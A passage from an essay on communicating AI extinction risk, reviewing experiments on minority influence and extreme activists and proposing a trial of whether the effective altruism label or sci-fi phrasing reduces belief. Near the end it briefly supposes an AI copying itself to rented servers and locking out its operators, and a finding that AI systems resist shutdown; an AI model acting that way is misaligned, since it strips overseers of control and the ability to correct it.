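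Some experimental evidence supports being consistent. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six people, including two actors who called the slides green. The other four people called about 8% of the slides green when the actors did so every time, and about 1% when the actors did so only two-thirds of the time. A small minority that never wavers can therefore influence a few people, even when it is wrong.

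The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Hurford was mainly warning against talking about many strange subjects at once, and Soares was talking about how to state a single one. An advocate can say plainly that AI might kill everyone without also bringing up shrimp welfare. If 73% of Americans are already concerned about human survival, an advocate who says this may not lose much credibility. The loss is probably greater where most people think the subject is silly, as they did in AI laboratories ten years ago.

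Softening a claim can lead to a loss of trust, which is a separate risk from seeming weird. A lobbyist who believes in a 30% chance of extinction but talks only about cybersecurity may get a meeting more easily. If the official later learns what the lobbyist believes, the official has good reason to trust the lobbyist less about everything. Leaving out an opinion on animal farming doesn't create this problem, because that isn't why the lobbyist asked for the meeting.

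### Activists who seem extreme

Research on other movements shows that an unappealing messenger can weaken a message. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), Nadia Bashir and colleagues found that people saw typical feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric. In one experiment, participants read an article urging them to live more sustainably. For some, the writer was a stereotypical environmentalist who held rallies outside chemical laboratories. For others, the writer was a milder environmentalist who organized fundraising events. A third group was told nothing about the writer's background. Participants were less willing to change their behavior when the advice came from the stereotypical activist.

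This is close to the experiment that research on AI risk lacks, because the advice stayed the same while the messenger changed. But the experiment measured willingness to act, and readers may have believed the claims about the climate while still not wanting to become people who protest outside laboratories.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments with 3,399 people. Extreme protests, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, reduced support for the movements behind them. Participants thought the protesters immoral and felt they had less in common with them. The dilemma is that such protests also attract the attention a movement needs.

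Extreme activists can nevertheless help moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people and found that a moderate group gained support when its movement included a radical one. The moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison. After Just Stop Oil disrupted a major British motorway in November 2022, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

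Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics produced this effect and radical aims did not, so their experiments don't support the hope that Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom makes a 10% estimate sound moderate. His opinion is extreme, but writing a book is not an extreme tactic. The experiments also don't confirm Olvera's worry that people who are sure of doom make everyone else in AI safety look foolish. They measured how much people supported a group, whereas the hope and the worry are both about how probable a claim seems. Hearing a figure of 95% might pull people's own estimates toward it, as the year 1215 did in the question about Einstein, or it might make them stop listening.

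### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial that varies the effective altruism label, or the strangeness of the AI risk claim, while keeping the argument the same. The label would be easier to vary, since participants could read the same argument attributed to "a researcher", "a researcher in the effective altruism movement" or "a researcher at a computer science department", and estimate the probability of disaster before and after reading it.

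If people's estimates typically vary by about 30 points, the trial would need roughly 1,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Researchers could afford that many ordinary participants, but most of them would not recognize the label. To find 3,200 people who already knew it, enough for two versions, researchers would have to screen about 160,000 Americans at the 2025 rate of awareness. They could instead explain the label to everyone, using a friendly description for some and a hostile one for others. The trial would then test how well the descriptions work, which is arguably what the politicians were doing in September.

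Varying the strangeness is harder. "AI will kill everyone" is a much stronger claim than "AI will cause serious accidents" and deserves a lower probability, so a reader who finds it less believable is not necessarily biased. The researchers would have to keep the predicted events identical and change only how they sound. For example, in one version a program could copy itself to rented servers and lock its operators out, while in the other a rogue superintelligence escapes its creators and enslaves their machines. If readers agree that both versions describe the same events but think the second is less likely, the difference is probably due to how it sounds.

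A further change would help separate a fair discount from mere stigma. Suppose the argument rests on a finding that AI systems resist being shut down, and the researchers tell half the participants that an independent laboratory repeated the test and got the same result. For that half, the speaker's reliability matters much less, so anyone who doubted the finding only because an effective altruist reported it should mostly stop doubting it. If the label lowers belief as much in that half as in the other, those participants are reacting to something other than the speaker's reliability.
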